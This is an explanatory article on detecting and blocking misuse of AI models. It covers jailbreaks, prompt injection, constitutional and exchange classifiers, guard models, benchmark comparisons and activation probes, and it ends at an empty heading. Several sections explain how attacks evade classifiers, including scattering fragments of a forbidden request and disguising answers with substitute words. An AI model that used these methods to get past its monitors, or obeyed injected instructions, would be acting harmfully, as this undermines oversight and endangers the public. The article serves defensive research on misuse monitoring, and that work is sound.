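# Detecting and blocking misuse of AI models: monitoring and jailbreak-robustness testing

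## What misuse safeguards must do, and why rare events are hard to catch

Large language models are programs that write text and code on request and increasingly operate other software by themselves as "agents". The companies that sell access to them publish rules on what customers may do. Misuse occurs when a person uses a model to cause harm that those rules forbid, such as preparing a chemical attack or breaking into a company's network. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, from training the model to refuse to closing accounts. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, guidance from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines safeguards more narrowly, as technical interventions that keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Read strictly, this definition excludes human investigators, who do much of the work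 of stopping misuse.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped produce, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its malicious use category covers fraud and other criminal content, influence campaigns, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.

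### Jailbreaks, injections and misbehaving models

A model that refuses a plain request for harmful help may still comply when someone phrases it differently. A jailbreak is an input strategy that gets a model to give help its safeguards should withhold. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from an industry consortium, separates the hazard (the harm an answer could do) from the attack (the method used to get the answer). One attack can be used for every hazard, and many attacks can be used for the same hazard. Ordinary safety tests mostly ask harmful questions plainly, so a good score on them doesn't show how well the model resists someone trying to get around its safeguards.

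The most worrying kind is the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires a mechanical recipe for turning a question into an input that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. A weapons project needs many answers, and someone who has found such a recipe can reuse it for each question.

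Prompt injection is a separate threat, in which a third party hides an instruction in an email, a web page or a tool's output, and an agent working for somebody else reads and follows it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, count this as misuse too, and argue that one monitor can cover both threats if it judges what the agent does instead of what people wrote to it. Their results give this some support. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99 on injections, while those that judged the conversation's content scored 0.52. Detecting an injection still leaves the question of how to respond, because the account holder is usually the victim. Closing the account would punish the wrong person and leave the attacker free to plant the same text elsewhere.

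A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. Bengio and colleagues classify this as a malfunction, and *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from the non-profit research group Redwood Research, sets it aside on the grounds that the remedies will mostly be separate. Such cases have no malicious customer to identify, and the model's own refusal, the first safeguard against misuse, is much less useful when the model itself may be the source of the harm.

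### One request, four layers

Suppose someone asks a commercial model for help with a forbidden step in making a chemical weapon. The first safeguard is the model's training. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that trains its assistant to follow a constitution, a written set of principles that rules out such answers. A refusal can prevent the harm entirely because the answer is never produced. But the model usually has access only to the current conversation, not to what the same person asked in other conversations or from other accounts.

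If the model would comply with a harmful request, a real-time monitor may still keep the harmful text from the user. A monitor is any system that reads model traffic and scores it for misuse. It is usually a classifier, a trained model that gives a text a harm score. In Clymer and colleagues' design, one classifier reads each request before the assistant receives it, and a second reads the request and answer together before the user gets anything. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also describes a milder option. When a classifier detects signs that a user may want spam or malware, the system can add instructions to the model's prompt that steer the answer, and it stops the response altogether only in a narrow set of cases. A real-time monitor has to score all traffic immediately, however, and Anthropic puts the volume at trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which models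 read and write.

Even after an answer goes out, human or automated reviewers can return to it with more time and context if the developer has stored a copy. Anthropic summarises single interactions and then analyses the summaries account by account, which reveals conduct that looks wrong only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation. Its investigators also look for odd spikes in an account's activity and compare what they find with outside reports on known attackers. This layer of review is the best placed to detect a decomposition attack, in which a harmful task is split into requests that each look harmless. However, it cannot undo the release of an answer. Pramod and colleagues give the example of stolen data, which a later flag cannot recover. The review also needs logs, so it is impossible under zero data retention, a contract by which the provider does not keep a customer's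 prompts and answers after processing.

The remaining safeguard is action against the account. In Clymer and colleagues' design, the developer suspends a user who keeps making suspicious requests, then warns them, then bans them, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. A ban blocks further requests from the account but does nothing about earlier ones. Its effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open a new account, so the design includes know-your-customer checks, which require the kind of proof of identity that banks ask for.

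*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) classes monitoring as a means of detection and escalation more than of direct risk reduction. That is a good description of log review but a poor one of a classifier that withholds answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, includes the response in its definition of monitoring, which must both flag an attempt to reach dangerous capabilities and act in time to prevent severe harm. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, observed that the developers' published safety frameworks mention refusal training and the monitoring of inputs and outputs only in general terms.

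Developers use several layers of safeguards for defence-in-depth, which Bengio and colleagues define as multiple independent safeguards, so that when one fails others still prevent the harm. The benefit depends on how independent the layers are. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a monitor catches 90%, independent failures would let 1% through. If the monitor catches exactly the requests that the model already refuses, 10% get through and the monitor adds nothing. Real systems fall somewhere between, but Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that all seven monitors in the main test caught a larger share of the requests the protected model would refuse than of those it would answer.

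### Thresholds and base rates

Most monitors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, the score at which the system acts. Pramod and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 10 and send a case to audit as soon as one message reaches the threshold. Two rates describe the result:

- Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that the monitor flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

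At a threshold of 1, the monitor flags everything, so the detection rate and the false positive rate are both 100%. At a threshold above the highest possible score, it flags nothing and both rates are zero. Between these extremes, the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. A pharmacologist's question might score 7 and a careful attacker's 6. A threshold of 8 misses the attacker, while a threshold of 6 flags both. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so the developer needs a better monitor to reduce both.

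Neither rate tells a reviewer how likely it is that the flag on the screen is real. That is precision, the share of flags that point to true harm, and it depends on how common harm is in the traffic. Write $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false positive rate and $p$ for the share of exchanges that are harmful. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

In a hypothetical example, a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 90%, so it catches 9 of the 10. It also flags 0.05% of the harmless exchanges, which is about 5,000 a day. Only 9 of the roughly 5,000 daily flags are therefore real, a precision of about 0.18%. A flag still raises the chance that an exchange is harmful from one in a million to about one in 560, but that is far too low to act on without further review.

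A false positive rate of 0.05% is already low. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that rate for refusals of harmless queries over a month of traffic to one of the company's models, using classifiers that read prompts and answers while the model produces the answers. Raising recall to 100% would barely improve precision, because it would add only one real case to the 9 already flagged. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold would reduce the flagged cases from about 5,000 to about 500, still including the 9 real ones.

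Tests hide this problem easily, because harm is common in test sets. The same monitor, with the same recall and false positive rate, gives these results as harm becomes rarer:

| Share of exchanges that are harmful | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 8% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 1 in a million | 0.18% |

Some evaluations correct for prevalence, though not by enough for this setting. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, recalculates precision for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of cases are harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict misbehaviour by a model, assumes 8%. Those shares may suit other kinds of harm, but precision would be far lower if only one case in a million were harmful. Pramod and colleagues avoid the dependence on prevalence by reporting recall at a false positive rate below 10%. That is a fair way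 to compare monitors, but on the illustrative traffic a 10% rate would mean a million false flags a day. A monitor that does well at that rate could do poorly at a limit 200 times stricter.

The number of false flags a provider can tolerate depends on what each flag triggers. If a person reads each one for five minutes, 5,000 flags take more than 400 hours, a day's work for about fifty full-time reviewers. If the system only declines to answer, the result is 5,000 annoyed customers. Redwood Research therefore proposes two thresholds. Humans might audit the most suspicious 0.2% of queries, while the system rejects the top 2% or passes them to a weaker model. A drawback of the looser threshold is that each rejection shows an attacker which attempts fail.

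The same essay gives the best reason to think rare misuse can be caught, which is that a monitor that misses most harmful queries can still catch a user who sends many of them. Suppose a biological weapons project takes 100 queries, and a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance that it misses all 100 is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so the provider has a 99.4% chance of catching the user before the work is done.

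That calculation assumes that the queries succeed or fail independently and come from one identifiable user. A jailbreak that reliably fools the monitor breaks the first assumption, though Redwood Research hopes that an attacker will be banned before getting enough tries to find one. Even if both assumptions hold, about one of 200 such attackers would be expected to finish. The essay therefore proposes a tripwire that would require the company to close the service or tighten it substantially if more than three criminal investigations into weapons attempts were open.

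### Why the topic of a request does not settle the matter

A provider cannot easily avoid scoring by banning dangerous subjects, because the same information can have both good and harmful uses. Bengio and colleagues use the term dual-use science for research that can benefit people, for instance in medicine, but can also help someone build a weapon. The same explanation of the weak points in a country's defences against biological threats could help a student, a health ministry or an attacker. Anthropic draws a line within chemistry, where its model should help with college homework but refuse to help synthesise the most tightly controlled chemical agents.

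Dual use also concentrates false positives on the people whose legitimate work looks most like misuse. Suppose that one in a thousand of the illustrative provider's exchanges, or 10,000 a day, concerns laboratory work with pathogens. If the false positive rate were 0.05% and all the false flags fell on those exchanges, half of them would be flagged. This is the extreme case, but an average over all traffic would not reveal it.

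In cyber security the overlap is wider still, since defenders look for the same vulnerabilities as attackers. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue against both banning topics and relying on what users say they intend. Topic bans shut out defenders, and stated intent is easy to fake. Models also give stated intent a lot of weight. Three leading models refused one request but carried out another that asked for identical actions and differed only in its opening remarks.

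Their alternative grades the technical content of a request on five properties. Two concern harm, measuring how much of an attack the answer would carry out and how bad the attack would be. Two concern benefit, measuring how much the answer would improve someone's defences and how often legitimate users ask for such things. The fifth, the level of expertise in the answer, affects both. Requests about the same software can therefore get very different grades. Searching the code for known types of flaw contributes little to an attack, writing a working exploit contributes a meaningful part, and finding live targets and running the exploit against them makes up nearly the whole attack. Linder and colleagues present the grades as structured expert judgement and leave each company to decide where to refuse. They also concede that grading one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many.

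Providers can tolerate less leakage in biology than in hacking. Redwood Research envisions biological misuse by a small group that lacks top experts and needs hundreds of queries' worth of advice, so even a few hundred successful queries could be too many. It proposes removing the relevant biology from the main model and offering it through a separate service with identity checks and heavier monitoring. Hacking skill is too close to ordinary programming to remove this way. But thousands of people already hack for pay, and a model mostly makes their labour cheaper, so Redwood estimates that keeping damage under 100 million dollars might only require holding misuse below about 100,000 queries. It made this estimate in the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, on the explicit assumption that models are not massively superhuman at hacking. The more a model can do that hired hackers cannot, the less misuse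 a provider can tolerate, as in biology.

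## Classifiers that read prompts and answers as they are produced

A provider has to stop a forbidden answer before the user has read it when even a few hundred successful queries could be too many, as with biological weapons. The best-documented system for this comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put one classifier in front of the company's model to read prompts and another behind it to read answers. They designed the pair to stop universal jailbreaks because a person without scientific training can't tell a correct laboratory instruction from a wrong one and so needs consistently reliable answers.

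### From a written list to a trained classifier

Training a classifier starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of the content the classifier should block and the content it should let through. For chemical weapons, the classifier should block requests about acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and about getting round export controls and suppliers' checks on orders. The list of permitted content is far longer. It covers school chemistry, medicines, cooking and everyday subjects such as film reviews. It also covers forging documents and hacking, because this classifier is meant to block only content related to chemical weapons. The model's own training has to handle other harmful requests, such as one for a phishing email.

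A language model then turns the list into training data. Sharma and colleagues used a version of their model trained only to be helpful, which rarely refuses, to write requests in every category and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filtered out the refusals. The researchers produced more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the same content in different wording. They also added ordinary harmless text collected from contractors, not from customers' conversations. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new data without gathering real examples by hand.

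Adding examples generated from the permitted side of the list to the pool of ordinary text improved robustness by more than 40%. This is probably because a classifier trained without examples of harmless chemistry alongside the forbidden kind gives high scores to both. The developer would then have to raise the threshold to avoid blocking harmless text, which lets more attacks through.

Both classifiers are language models given further training, called fine-tuning, on these examples. In the improved version of the system, they started as copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they protected. Sharma and colleagues got the best results when they started from the raw pretrained model. Starting from the finished assistant worked less well, probably because its existing standard for harm differed from the constitution's. For example, it might treat all talk of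 explosives as harmful, whereas the constitution covered only chemical weapons.

The last step is to choose a threshold for each classifier. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit capped the increase in refusals at 0.5 percentage points on the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Another capped it at 5 points on OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests.

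An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product. The improved pair of classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. According to Anthropic, they cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, using techniques held out of the classifiers' training data for the test. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, an estimate based on the company's prices and a sample of 1,000 exchanges. Inputs in that sample averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600, so nearly all the text the classifiers had to read was input.

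Wrongful refusals were more frequent in chemistry. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. They flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, compared with 1.5% of the questions in an easier exam set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same robustness, so the small ones probably could not interpret advanced chemistry well enough to distinguish it from forbidden chemistry.

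### Scoring an answer before it is finished

An output classifier has to assess an answer before it is complete, because chat services show the answer word by word as the model writes it. A classifier that ran only on the finished answer would either delay every answer or flag harmful text after the user had read it.

Write the answer as tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$, and let $y$ be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. After token $k$ the classifier gives a probability $p_k$ that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, using only the first $k$ tokens. If $p_k$ exceeds the threshold, the system stops the stream, and the user keeps whatever has already appeared. Training minimises

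$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_k)$$

The sum compares the prediction at every position with the label of the whole answer, so a classifier that recognises harm early has a lower loss than one that recognises it late. The comparison uses binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. The other term, with weight $\lambda$, is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, and it limits overfitting to the labels.

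The system cannot undo a stop, so only the highest score so far matters in use. In training, Sharma and colleagues therefore replace the score at each position with the running maximum. Doing this from the start would correct only the highest-scoring token and could make learning unstable, so they begin with the plain scores and shift gradually to the maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

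If a system stops an answer at the first high score, longer harmless answers are more likely to be cut off by mistake. If each token of a harmless answer had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, the system would cut off about 0.6% of 600-token answers, more than the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured. This overstates the problem because the scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated, but designers still have to choose how easily the system should stop an answer. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming systems, counts an answer as unsafe if the detector triggers at any point. The system in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) also scores the risk of each partial answer, but it uses a debounced rule, which is designed to ignore momentary spikes.

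Labels for whole answers also cause a problem when two answers share a harmless opening but only one goes on to something dangerous. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a standard loss then pushes the predicted probability of harm for the opening towards 0.5. Some other streaming systems learn from labels on individual tokens. This avoids the problem, but a person or a model has to mark where the harm begins.

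A classifier that reads an answer as it is produced may stop it only after harmful text has appeared. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. Where only the output classifier had caught the attempt, they cut the answer at the token that crossed the threshold and had a language model judge the text up to that point. It found 117 of these fragments harmful, so the system stopped the answer too late in 1.17% of attempts, in addition to the 3.3% that it did not block at all. Errors in the surrounding software can also make a good classifier fail. In a public test of the prototype, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one participant's report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found the error.

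### Reading the answer together with the prompt

The input classifier receives the prompt before any answer exists, and the output classifier receives the answer without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found two classes of attack that exploit this separation. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters fragments of a forbidden request through a longer, harmless-looking text, and the model puts them back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance by replacing sensitive words with innocent ones. Some of these disguised answers make sense only to a reader who has the prompt.

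Both kinds of attack tend to make the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack that combined fragments with disguised answers, and to 32% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way receives less reliable help, which matters when the attacker cannot check it. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two results suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

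Cunningham and colleagues address this problem with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. It reads the prompt alone first, as an input classifier does, and then scores the answer in small batches of tokens as the model produces them. The system stores its computations on the prompt so it doesn't have to repeat them for each batch. The exchange classifier needed no special training, because it is their standard input classifier run on the answer as well as the prompt.

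Reading the prompt and answer together helps a classifier detect disguised language and scattered requests. An answer full of harmless-sounding substitutes looks innocent alone, but the prompt usually explains what the substitutes mean. When a request is scattered across the prompt, each fragment may look harmless, but the model often reassembles them at the start of its answer, in a form that resembles the ciphers the classifier has learned to block. The classifier can then connect the reassembled request to the fragments in the prompt.

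This explanation of why the exchange classifier works began as a hypothesis, and the main results do not separate attacks by type. Overall, they favour the new design, as human testers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as in the earlier pair of classifiers. The two designs protected different models, though the researchers doubt that this made much difference.

The exchange classifier gave better coverage but cost about 50% more to run than the earlier pair. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku throughout, whereas the pair used a small model to read the answers. The 50% applies only to the cost of the safeguard, so if a pair added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, an exchange classifier would add about 36%.

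On production traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries, compared with 0.073% for the pair of separate classifiers. The pair had the same basic design as the first system, from 2025, but that system refused far more, at 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues had set both newer systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a stricter limit than in the earlier work, and had trained them on a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the fall in refusals since the first system therefore seems to come from training and calibration, and less of it from reading the two sides of the exchange together.

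### Guard models for many kinds of harm

Anthropic's classifiers protect its own models, and other companies cannot install them. A business that builds a product on an open model can instead use a guard model, a ready-made classifier trained on a broad list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard 4, a widely known example, has 12 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer family of guard models from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. They come in three sizes of up to 8 billion parameters and support 119 languages and dialects.

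A broad guard model has to serve customers who disagree about what is harmful. The Qwen team therefore added a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". To assign it, they split more than 1.19 million training examples into two halves and trained a strict and a lenient model on each half by changing the proportion of safe and unsafe examples. They used each pair of models to label the other half, and marked an example as controversial when the two models gave it different labels. Customers can run the guard in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

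One version of Qwen3Guard judges a complete prompt or answer. The other adds a small component that scores each token as the answer streams, which the Qwen team says reduces accuracy modestly. Qwen3Guard's list of harms ranges from violence and self-harm to copyright violation and false claims about governments. It has no separate category for weapons of mass destruction, so for a provider mainly concerned about chemical weapons, it defines harmful content much less precisely than Anthropic's constitution does.

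The developer's comparison with its rivals needs careful reading. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On seven English sets of prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard averages 90.0, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard-Qwen, another guard model, and 75.9 for Llama Guard 4. But the Qwen team used whichever of Qwen3Guard's two modes scored better on each set, while a customer has to choose a mode without knowing the correct answers. With one mode throughout, Qwen3Guard averages about 86 in either mode, slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen and still well above Llama Guard 4.

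### The BELLS study

Developers' own tables don't show how guard products compare with the simpler option of asking a strong general model whether a request is harmful. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) makes that comparison with a benchmark called BELLS. The title comes from an old argument in AI research that general methods that use more computing power tend to beat specialised ones.

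BELLS sorts prompts by harmfulness (benign, borderline or harmful) and by whether the user asks directly or through a jailbreak. The dataset has 990 direct prompts, split equally among the three levels of harm, and more than 5,000 versions rewritten with jailbreak techniques. This design distinguishes monitors that detect harm from those that only recognise the style of a jailbreak. A monitor that detects harm should flag a harmful request in plain words but not a recipe request in a jailbreak template, while one that only recognises style would do the opposite.

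Several products seemed to respond to a prompt's style rather than its harmfulness. LLM Guard, an open-source tool, caught about 80% of harmful requests inside jailbreaks but only 0.2% of direct ones. Meta's Prompt Guard caught about 55% of those inside jailbreaks and 5% of direct ones. (The paper's summary table appears to have swapped the two detection columns, since its breakdown by type of harm shows LLM Guard's detection rate near zero on direct prompts.) GPT-4, with a one-line instruction to classify the prompt as harmful or benign, caught about 87% of both kinds and flagged 1.5% of benign prompts. All six general models in the main ranking ranked above all five specialised products.

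The ranking depends on a combined score. As the post that accompanied the paper, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, explains, each of the two detection rates counts for a quarter and the absence of false positives for half. With $d$ for detection of direct requests, $a$ for detection of jailbreaks and $f$ for the false positive rate on direct benign prompts,

$$\text{BELLS score} = 0.25\,d + 0.25\,a + 0.5\,(1 - f)$$

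A monitor that never flags anything scores 0.5. LLM Guard scores 0.70 even though it misses nearly every harmful request made in plain words. The formula also leaves out harmless requests in jailbreak templates, so it does not penalise monitors that mistake style for harm, an error the two axes can expose. These quirks favour the specialised products, but the general models still score higher. Even so, at GPT-4's false positive rate, a provider handling 10 million exchanges a day would wrongly flag about 150,000 of them.

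Mariaccia and colleagues also ran Llama Guard 4 on the direct prompts. It caught 70% of those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while all six general models caught 100%. There were only about 30 such prompts, so the difference is roughly nine prompts. On harmful "expert advice", Llama Guard 4 caught 47% and the general models caught between 3% and 30%. That result probably reflects disagreement about what counts as harm more than a lack of ability. According to the accompanying post, the general models' scores may partly measure their developers' policies.

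The same study found that models often answer requests even though they label them harmful when asked to judge them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour and judgement conflicted on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half. These figures also include cases where a model refuses a request that it judges benign, so they do not measure the share of dangerous answers. The study does show that asking a model separately to judge a request can catch some misuse that its own refusals miss. This qualifies Karne's finding that monitors mostly catch what the model already refuses.

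The authors ran the main tests in January and February 2025, and the contest has since become closer. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 33 systems, including Qwen3Guard and newer general models, and measured speed and cost as well as accuracy. On direct requests and ordinary answers, trained guards now match the best general models. On jailbreaks they do not:

| What the monitor judged | System | Type | Detection | False positive rate |
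|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | trained guard | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Direct prompts | gpt-oss-120b | general model | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Answers | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | trained guard | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Answers | GPT-5.2 | general model | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | trained guard | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | general model | 90.5% | 15.9% |

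The trained guards were about five times faster on direct prompts and answers. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, has the highest jailbreak detection rate only because it flags nearly everything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. Newer or larger versions of general models seldom caught more jailbreaks and mainly raised fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 78% and its predecessor 77%, but the false positive rate fell from 26% to 14%. Waibl and colleagues conclude that their results refine the bitter lesson instead of confirming it.

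The zeros in the table are limited evidence of a low false positive rate because the test contains only 300 benign direct prompts, all of them unambiguously harmless. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless prompts, ten times the rate Anthropic now reports on real traffic, would still have about a one in five chance of making no errors on 300 of them. Synthetic test data can also mislead. In a first run, a small Mistral model won easily with a score of 97%, but the researchers noticed that another Mistral model had written many of the harmful prompts. After they had these prompts paraphrased, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially.

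### Training on one domain against asking a stronger model

Neither benchmark includes Anthropic's classifiers, because outsiders cannot run them separately. However, Sharma and colleagues compared two ways of protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet against chemical weapons requests. One used their fine-tuned pair of Haiku classifiers, and the other used Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, prompted with detailed instructions to act as a monitor. They tested the prompted monitor with the instructions alone, with time to reason before answering, and with 32 examples from the training data. The fine-tuned pair stopped more jailbreaks than any of these versions, refused fewer harmless conversations and cost less to run. More examples improved the prompted monitor, but it still performed worse than the fine-tuned pair.

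This is direct evidence that a provider should not simply ask the strongest model available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had caught every weapons prompt in the direct part of BELLS, but a smaller model from the same family, with the right training, did better when the prompts were jailbreaks and the limit on false positives was strict. However, the evidence comes from the classifiers' developer. The researchers also chose thresholds to suit their jailbreak dataset, and the held-out attacks belong to the same collection. Adjusting only two thresholds is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, but an outside test would be stronger evidence.

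Other results from the same work support the bitter lesson. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, robustness rose consistently with size. Their classifiers also start from a general language model and draw on its existing knowledge of chemistry, languages and codes, which the weakest products in BELLS seem to lack. Mariaccia and colleagues therefore count constitutional classifiers as generalists, which is a fair description of how they work but weakens the claim considerably. If a fine-tuned specialist counts as a generalist, the lesson is only that a monitor needs a capable underlying model, which leaves open whether to train that model for the task.

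A general model asked whether a prompt is harmful applies its own developer's idea of harm, whereas training on the constitution teaches a classifier exactly where to separate one set of chemical topics from harmless related ones. The classifier does not detect harms outside those topics. Sharma and colleagues did not train their chemical weapons classifiers to recognise plans for a bank robbery, for example, and a provider that also wants to catch fraud or self-harm needs more lists and calibration, or a broad guard model alongside.

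## Cheap detectors and cascades

The classifiers described so far are separate language models that process everything the protected model reads and writes. This repeats much of the work the protected model has already done, and that model's internal calculations hold a good deal of information about what the text means. A probe is a very small classifier that uses those calculations as its input. It needs almost no extra compute, so a provider can run it on every exchange and use a larger classifier only on the few that look suspicious, an arrangement called a cascade.

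### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. These depend on both the token and the text before it, so the word "reaction" has different activations in a school chemistry question and in a film review.

A linear probe has one weight for each activation. For each token, it multiplies every activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The result is a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ then turns the logit into a probability of harm:

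$$z_t = w^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the constant. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, a logit of 4 about 98% and a logit of −4 about 2%. Training changes only the weights and the constant, not the protected model.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested a probe that reads the activations from all layers as one list. About 1.4% of the jailbreak attempts in their test set got past it, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, they estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each activation. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, needs about 8 billion operations to read one token, roughly 21,000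 times as many.

A probe needs the protected model's activations, so only someone who runs that model can use one. Closed-model services normally return text, not activations, so a business that builds on such a service still needs a guard model or another external monitor.

### Training a probe on unfinished answers

A probe that scores an answer as the model writes it shares two problems with the output classifiers in Anthropic's first system. A single high score stops the answer, and the training labels describe whole exchanges, not individual tokens. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed the training in two ways to address these problems.

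The first change is to average the logits over a sliding window of the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

The probe's logits are averaged over a window of $M = 16$ tokens. If fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one outlier has a logit of +20, the average is −2.5 and the answer continues. Harmful text should produce high logits over many consecutive tokens, so it still raises the average. Much shorter and much longer windows both gave worse results. When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the window. It combines each new logit with a running average, so the system stores only one number between tokens.

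The second change gives some positions more influence on training than others:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} a_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

As before, $y$ is the label of the whole exchange and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The weights $a_t$ add up to 1 and are largest where the probe is most confident of harm. The temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated they are. A very high temperature makes all positions count equally, and a very low one makes only the highest score count. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a temperature of 1.

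The weighting deals with the harmless opening that a harmful and a harmless answer may share. One copy of the opening has the label 1 and the other the label 0, so if the probe gives it a probability $p$, an unweighted loss charges

$$-\log p - \log(1-p)$$

for the two copies together, which is lowest at $p = 0.5$, although nothing in the opening is harmful. A threshold low enough to catch more attacks would then cut off harmless answers.

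With the weights, the probe can score the opening of the harmful answer as harmless with almost no increase in the loss. If the probe gives a logit of −4 at 100 positions in the opening and +4 at 100 positions in the dangerous part, each position in the opening has about one three-thousandth of the weight of a dangerous one. The opening then adds about 0.001 to the loss, compared with about 2 if all positions counted equally.

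In a harmless answer, the same weights penalise false alarms. If 199 positions have a logit of −4 and one has +4, that one gets about 94% of the weight. This is appropriate because one false alarm would have stopped the answer. Weighting positions by the absolute value of their logits would defeat the purpose, because it would also penalise the probe for confidently and correctly classifying the opening of a harmful answer as harmless.

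The researchers tested on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. Each change lowered the attack success rate, and the two together lowered it most. The combination also did better than the gradual shift to a running maximum that Sharma and colleagues had used in the first system. With every detector set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe stopped more attacks than a separate classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 and nearly as many as one built from Haiku 4.5 itself. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A provider that relied on the probe alone would refuse more legitimate questions from chemists and biologists, even if its average refusal rate seemed acceptable.

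### What a cascade costs

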